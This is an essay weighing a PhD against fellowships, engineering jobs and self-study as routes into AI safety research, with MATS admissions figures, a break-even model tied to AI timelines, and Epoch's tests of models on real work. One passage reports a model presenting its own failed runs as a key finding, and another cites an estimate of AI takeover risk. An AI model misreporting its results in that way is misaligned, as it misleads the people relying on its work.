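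Step 1 should relieve some of this pressure, because a failed experiment is still useful to a student who wants to learn and learns something from it. Graduate school has other risks. Rogers-Smith notes that some people drift into doctorates because they did well as undergraduates, without knowing what to expect, and then burn out. The guide advises against a doctorate for anyone who wouldn't thrive with plenty of freedom, weak incentives and perhaps little support. Critch valued that freedom, so a programme that suits one student very well could make another miserable.

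When Raemon reposted his account on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people interested in effective altruism, a commenter objected to what it implied about how the field should grow. If people had to save money, study alone and then publish something impressive before anyone noticed them, the field would lose talented people who couldn't afford the break, who became depressed working alone, or who at first cared more about interesting problems than about existential risk. The commenter also argued that studying alone was inefficient because many important ideas were not public, and that newcomers would bear the risk while others got most of the benefit. The commenter said they had worded the objection more strongly than they believed it.

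Raemon replied that he was describing an option for some people, not a plan for the whole field. He also wanted mentoring and training programmes, and said newcomers had to manage alone only because there were too few mentors. He said the time off was for learning about the problem, not for writing papers alone. This answers most of the objection, but not the point about risk. Critch's own answer, in Raemon's paraphrase, was that donors would struggle to tell which applicants deserved two or three years of support, whereas people who paid for themselves would benefit anyway from understanding a technology that might upend their lives. That gives donors good reason to be careful but doesn't help a talented person with no savings.

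Graduate students are usually paid, but they have less control over their time. Someone who spends $40,000 a year would need $120,000 to follow Critch's advice, and would spend up to $80,000 of it during two years of study. A commenter on the 2018 email reported that a first-year doctoral student in Switzerland earned about $40,000 without teaching. But a student who can keep only one day a week for her own questions gets the equivalent of one year of full-time study over a five-year doctorate, and Critch would consider those scattered days less useful than an unbroken year. She does much better if her thesis is on something she needs to understand anyway.

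Grants offer a third way to pay for the time. *Reflections on my 5 month AI alignment upskilling grant* is a first-hand account by someone who received money for study, tutoring and computing, and who says that applying takes an hour or two. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers concerned about existential risk have since built their own intellectual community outside universities, leaving behind academia's problems and perhaps some of its strengths. One strength a self-funded student loses is regular criticism from people who know more than she does. Raemon's account recommends sharing written plans with two to four people who think differently from one another, but she has to find them and persuade them to read carefully. Savings therefore suit a person who already knows what she wants to find out and who could check her answers. A beginner who can't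 yet tell her good ideas from her bad ones has more to gain from an attentive adviser.

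## Deciding in 2026 whether a PhD is still the way to learn

Two months before Critch's email appeared, Jan Leike of DeepMind's safety team recommended a doctorate in machine learning to anyone in a position to do one, citing the team's hiring needs. *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018) quotes him as saying that the team most lacked people with that training or equivalent experience. Critch recommended graduate school as a place to learn, so his advice depends on what a newcomer could learn elsewhere. In 2026, a newcomer can also join a fellowship with a mentor, take an engineering job on a safety team, or study independently.

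### Getting a place

The free summer fellowship that MIRI helped to run in 2018 lasted less than three weeks. MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security), a nonprofit, now pays newcomers to do research under an experienced mentor for 10 to 12 weeks. MATS (2026) offers fellows in the January 2027 cohort $6,400 a month, housing, meals and up to $16,000 a month for computing on technical projects. Applications for that cohort closed on 6 September, but MATS now runs three cohorts a year. If each has about 120 fellows, as recent cohorts have, there will be about 360 places a year.

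MATS received 2,203 applications for summer 2026 and made 126 offers, a rate of 5.7%, according to its *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026). Four cohorts earlier it received 1,184 applications, according to its *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026). About 6.4% of people who chose the empirical track got an offer from MATS, compared with 2.2% of those who chose computing infrastructure, though applicants could choose more than one track.

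A rejection is weak evidence about ability. In an internal analysis, MATS (2026) compared applications from three earlier cohorts with the ratings mentors later gave. The applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings. A coding test predicted who got in but not how mentors rated them. Mentors rated only the people MATS had admitted, most of whom presumably tested well, so the test may still screen out weak programmers. A publication record was the most consistent signal, and references from AI safety organisations also helped applicants get in. A rejected applicant can work on both. About 26% of the summer 2026 applicants had applied before, according to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* (2026).

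MATS reports that 80% of the fellows who finished before 2025 now work directly in AI safety or security. The programme is so selective that many of them might have found such jobs even if it had taught them nothing.

Most AI companies don't require a doctorate for engineering jobs. Commenters in 2024 agreed that OpenAI and Anthropic often hired people without one, and that DeepMind had required one only for research scientists. One commenter had joined OpenAI with no undergraduate degree after publishing papers on their own, but warned others not to generalise from this unusual case. The main attraction of independent study is that it has no admissions process, but this also means that nobody has agreed to read the work.

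### What a doctorate teaches

Gleave (2024), in *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, argued that newcomers undervalued doctorates as training for research leads. Adam Gleave had finished his own at Berkeley in 2022 and founded the safety research organisation FAR.AI. But he thought a doctorate was not the best preparation for most safety roles. He wrote that someone who wants to be a strong contributor to experiments should join a good team as an engineer, because they will learn to build and run things faster there. He also saw limited use for a doctorate in communications, operations or project management.

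His case for future research leads depends on how people learn to judge ideas. Testing an idea can take six months, so a researcher working alone learns how two ideas turn out each year. If she brings an experienced adviser one idea a week, she gets about fifty predictions a year, with reasons. She can then try to predict what the adviser will think, do the same with other good researchers, and eventually disagree with them for reasons of her own. But an adviser's prediction is only a substitute for a result, and she will quickly learn to make mediocre predictions if her adviser's are mediocre.

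Gleave doubted that the other routes gave people this practice. Companies and nonprofits usually assign engineers to someone else's agenda. Independent researchers can choose their own, but few find a mentor who will meet with them for an hour every other week, which he considered the minimum for most people. A commenter disagreed, pointing to the number of mentors who volunteer for MATS. Another replied that a few months of mentoring can't replace several years of it.

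Gleave also conceded that a doctorate trains students to predict whether a project will work but does very little to help them judge whether the result would matter for safety. Critch was testing that second judgement when he asked climate scientists how their work would have an impact. Students have to learn it elsewhere. Gleave suggested writing one- or two-page proposals and asking safety researchers whether the result would help and other AI researchers whether the project is feasible.

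### Advisers, computing and speed

One commenter thought Gleave had missed the most important objection. The commenter wrote that many doctoral programmes teach bad methods of inference and a writing style meant to sound clever, and that some reward fraud. If the only available adviser doesn't do clear and honest work, the commenter argued, almost any other job would be better preparation for research.

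Gleave agreed that students should look for an honest adviser and question current students before accepting an offer, but he rejected the last step. He argued that even an ordinary programme trains students to compare a method against a baseline, repeat an experiment with different random seeds and report confidence intervals. He often found these practices missing from safety research by people without a doctorate or close mentoring. Most people he had seen study under flawed advisers became fine researchers. He acknowledged that universities may simply have selected people who would have done well anywhere, a problem the MATS figure shares.

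*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* is a later essay by someone who quit a doctorate in technical AI safety in Germany. It argues that most academic papers change nothing, partly because academics don't hear which problems are urgent inside AI companies. It says some academics "invent a problem, convince themselves it's important", and spend years on it. Critch described this kind of rationalisation, but the people doing it here may have chosen safety as their subject from the start.

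The essay and Gleave's post contradict each other about feedback. Gleave expects a student to hear every week whether her ideas are any good. The essay describes students who work alone, see a supervisor perhaps once a week, and wait months or years to learn whether a project succeeded, with a supervisor who may not know their topic well. Both descriptions are probably accurate for some laboratories, so an applicant needs to find out which kind she would be joining. She can ask current students when their supervisor last talked them out of a bad idea, and how long they had spent on it.

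Universities also have less computing power than companies. Transformer reported in late 2025 that training a leading model took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars. The essay's writer, when asked, called this a "medium-sized deal" for a doctoral student. Academics can test many ideas on models with around 7 billion parameters, small by current standards, and can study how models work or build benchmarks without training anything large. It was harder to measure the loss from experiments the writer thought of but never tried. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that many researchers feel they have to work in industry to study the most advanced models. But Transformer also reported that access varies within companies, and that some employees say they have little more than academics do.

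Academia's slow pace is harder to fix. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, complained that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, a delay he compared to three years in other fields. A student can post her results online immediately, but she still has to write the papers her degree requires.

The essay makes one argument for doctorates that Gleave doesn't. If a safety organisation rejects an applicant, it will hire someone else who cares about safety. A PhD place might otherwise go to someone with no interest in safety, so a student who takes it may increase the total number of safety researchers.

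### How much the training has to be worth

A doctorate delays a researcher's best work, which is a bigger problem if human research will soon stop mattering. Under Gleave's post, one commenter warned against confusing "within ten years" with "in about ten years". Given an even chance of transformative AI within ten years, it could arrive in one, and five years of study might all be wasted. Another replied that research doesn't have to be useful in every possible future. A doctorate that tripled the quality of someone's work could be worth it even if it halved the time they had to do it.

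A simple model, meant as an illustration and not a forecast, shows when each commenter is right. Suppose the chance that human research still matters halves every *M* years. A researcher who starts work without a PhD produces one unit of useful research a year. A doctoral student produces a fraction *c* of that for *D* years, then *k* units a year.

With *M* and *D* both at five years, half of the direct researcher's expected contribution falls in the first five years and half comes later. A student who contributes nothing during her doctorate loses the first half, so she has to be twice as productive afterwards to catch up. In general, the doctorate breaks even when

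*k* = *c* + (1 − *c*) × 2^(*D*/*M*).

If *M* is ten years and the student produces nothing for five, *k* is about 1.4, so a doctorate that tripled her output would easily be worth it. If *M* is less than about 3.2 years, tripling her output is not enough.

Current views about AI support very different values of *M*. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) when most of its panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). To qualify, a commercially available system would have to outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this before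 2100 and, if it happens, a median date of 2050. Superforecasters gave 2047.

Paul Christiano, who now heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, expects trouble much sooner. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that he opened a lecture in Toronto in November 2026 by saying there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", meaning that AI systems pursue their own goals and people can no longer stop them. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) reports that he puts the risk near 50% if AI companies take no proactive steps. In an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he put the risk of takeover in the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, and gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down.

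The table treats each estimate as if it were a constant yearly risk that human research stops mattering, and assumes a five-year doctorate.

| Estimate | *M* in years | *k* if the student produces nothing useful | *k* if she produces half as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert median of 2050 for general AI | 24 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 10% chance of takeover in a year | 6.6 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| A middle case, for comparison | 5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
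| 50% chance of takeover in three years | 3 | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| One-in-three chance of superintelligence in a year | 1.7 | 7.6 | 4.3 |

These estimates concern different events, and none of them is the one the model depends on, which is human safety research ceasing to be useful. Three of the rows come from one person in one month, yet the improvements they imply range from modest to implausible. Human safety research could become useless well before any takeover, if AI systems do it better, or it could remain useful for a while after superintelligence exists. The panel's definition covers every mainly non-physical occupation, so AI might replace safety researchers years before it met that standard, in which case 24 years would be too long.

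The panel may also underestimate near-term progress. It predicted that by the end of 2026 a model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert about 3.4 hours. An early version of Anthropic's Mythos reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, while the survey was still open. But the panel gave only a 25% chance of general AI by 2039, assuming it comes this century. A constant risk with a half-life of 24 years would reach 25% by 2036, so the first row slightly overstates the danger of waiting implied by the panel's forecast.

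The model leaves out several things that could change the decision. A direct researcher also improves with experience. If her output rises by half after five years, the student in the middle case who produced half as much has to reach 2.0, not 1.5. The direct route may not be open to the student, in which case she should compare the doctorate with what she would do instead. Research done shortly before a dangerous system appears may also matter more than the same work done years earlier, or may come too late for anyone to use.

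Nobody has measured *k*. It may be below one for a future engineer, if Gleave is right that engineers learn faster in companies, and then a doctorate never makes up for the time it takes, no matter how far off powerful AI is. A *k* of three is possible for a future research lead because a few people produce much of the best research, but for the same reason it is hard for any one student to expect.

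She has more control over *c*. One of Gleave's commenters pointed out that doctoral students spend most of their time on research, so a student who works on safety from the beginning may lose little. This is a difficulty for Critch's plan, because learning first means accepting a low *c* throughout Step 1. That matters little if *M* is 24 years and a great deal if it is three. Calling every exercise a contribution would raise the stated value of *c* without increasing what she contributes.

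Advice about timelines has changed since Critch's email. In *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* (March 2023), Alex Lawsen told readers to weigh how well a particular doctorate suited them more heavily than median forecasts. That advice still works for someone who accepts the panel's dates, but for someone who agrees with Christiano, the date matters as much as the fit.

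80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, long treated the doctorate as a good option for researchers. Its older *AI safety researcher career review* said that a PhD in machine learning also opened up work in policy and applied AI, but that engineers didn't need one. In *Benjamin Todd on why we're updating our career advice* (2026), an interview recorded in May, the 80,000 Hours co-founder argues that AI could automate AI research within a few years. Todd considers three timelines, from a couple of years to a few decades. On the shortest, a student who starts a doctorate now won't finish it in time. Qureshi notes that Todd also sets out a way to move into work on AI risk within months.

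### Which research skills are still worth learning

AI systems already do part of what a doctoral student used to spend years practising. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, gave leading models some of its staff's regular work and graded the results as it would grade an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reports that the best two models met 65% of the requirements on average. They did better at clearly defined coding and data analysis than at work involving judgement. Epoch dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Claude Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and the group now partly automates that step.

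When GPT-6 Astra had to run a small pilot experiment on other models, it set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models, a mistake that would be familiar to anyone who has supervised a student.

Three weeks later, Hong (2026) tested newer systems in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of the six models met Epoch's standard for an employee on any task, although Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble identifying important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

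So a newcomer in late 2026 gets less than she would have in 2018 from practising routine plots and standard code, and more from learning to choose a question, doubt a surprising result and tell which of ten findings deserves a paper. These are close to the skills Gleave wanted research leads to learn. *PhD Resources*, an academic's guide updated for 2026, similarly advises students to use AI heavily, stop pursuing small benchmark gains, and ask what would be left to do once they had a team of strong AI agents.

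She still has to learn the basics, though. Someone who has never set an output limit badly herself may not think to check whether 22% of the runs failed for that reason. The re-implementation project from the previous section would still teach her this, if she does enough of the debugging herself. Someone also has to know that one random seed isn't enough, even though an AI agent can run an experiment with ten in an afternoon.

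Epoch's tasks come from a single organisation, and they show what models could do in the autumn of 2026. A student who starts a five-year PhD in 2027 will use her training in 2032, and by then models may also be good at choosing questions. A fellow who learns the same skills in January can use them in April. AI progress therefore makes what a good doctorate teaches more valuable, but it also makes spending five years on one harder to justify.

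### Trying a route before committing to it

PhD students can leave before the five years are up, as Bilal Chughtai pointed out in November 2024 in *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*. Chughtai also warned that leaving may upset an adviser and make academics warier of safety students. The writer who quit in Germany had promised themselves beforehand that they would review the decision. When the time came, they were unhappy and unproductive and no longer believed in the work's impact, and the promise made it easier to leave.

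By the model's rough estimate, with *M* at three years, a student who spends one year on a PhD, produces nothing useful and leaves no better trained loses about 21% of her expected contribution. If she does half as much useful research as she would have done elsewhere, she loses about 10%. On the same assumptions, she loses about 5% by spending twelve weeks on a fellowship, even if she produces nothing. Someone who can get into a fellowship can therefore find out whether she likes research, at little loss, before she applies for a PhD that takes several years.

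Lawsen gave similar advice in 2023, calling it a mistake to start a PhD before checking whether one could go straight into the field. Gleave thought a year or two as an engineer could be a good start for a future research lead. But he warned that going back to a student's income afterwards feels like a large pay cut, and he suggested keeping to a strict budget while earning more.

Some people can combine a PhD with a fellowship. A commenter on the essay against doctorates called a PhD the easiest source of research funding for anyone who doesn't already have one, and pointed out that students can attend fellowships while enrolled. This combination suits an applicant with an attentive adviser, a thesis on safety and no job offer. Gleave himself thought that an engineering job at a leading safety nonprofit was probably better than a doctorate at a low-ranked university where nobody worked on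 safety. An applicant should therefore apply for PhD programs, fellowships and jobs at the same time and compare her offers, starting with who would supervise her and how often they would talk.
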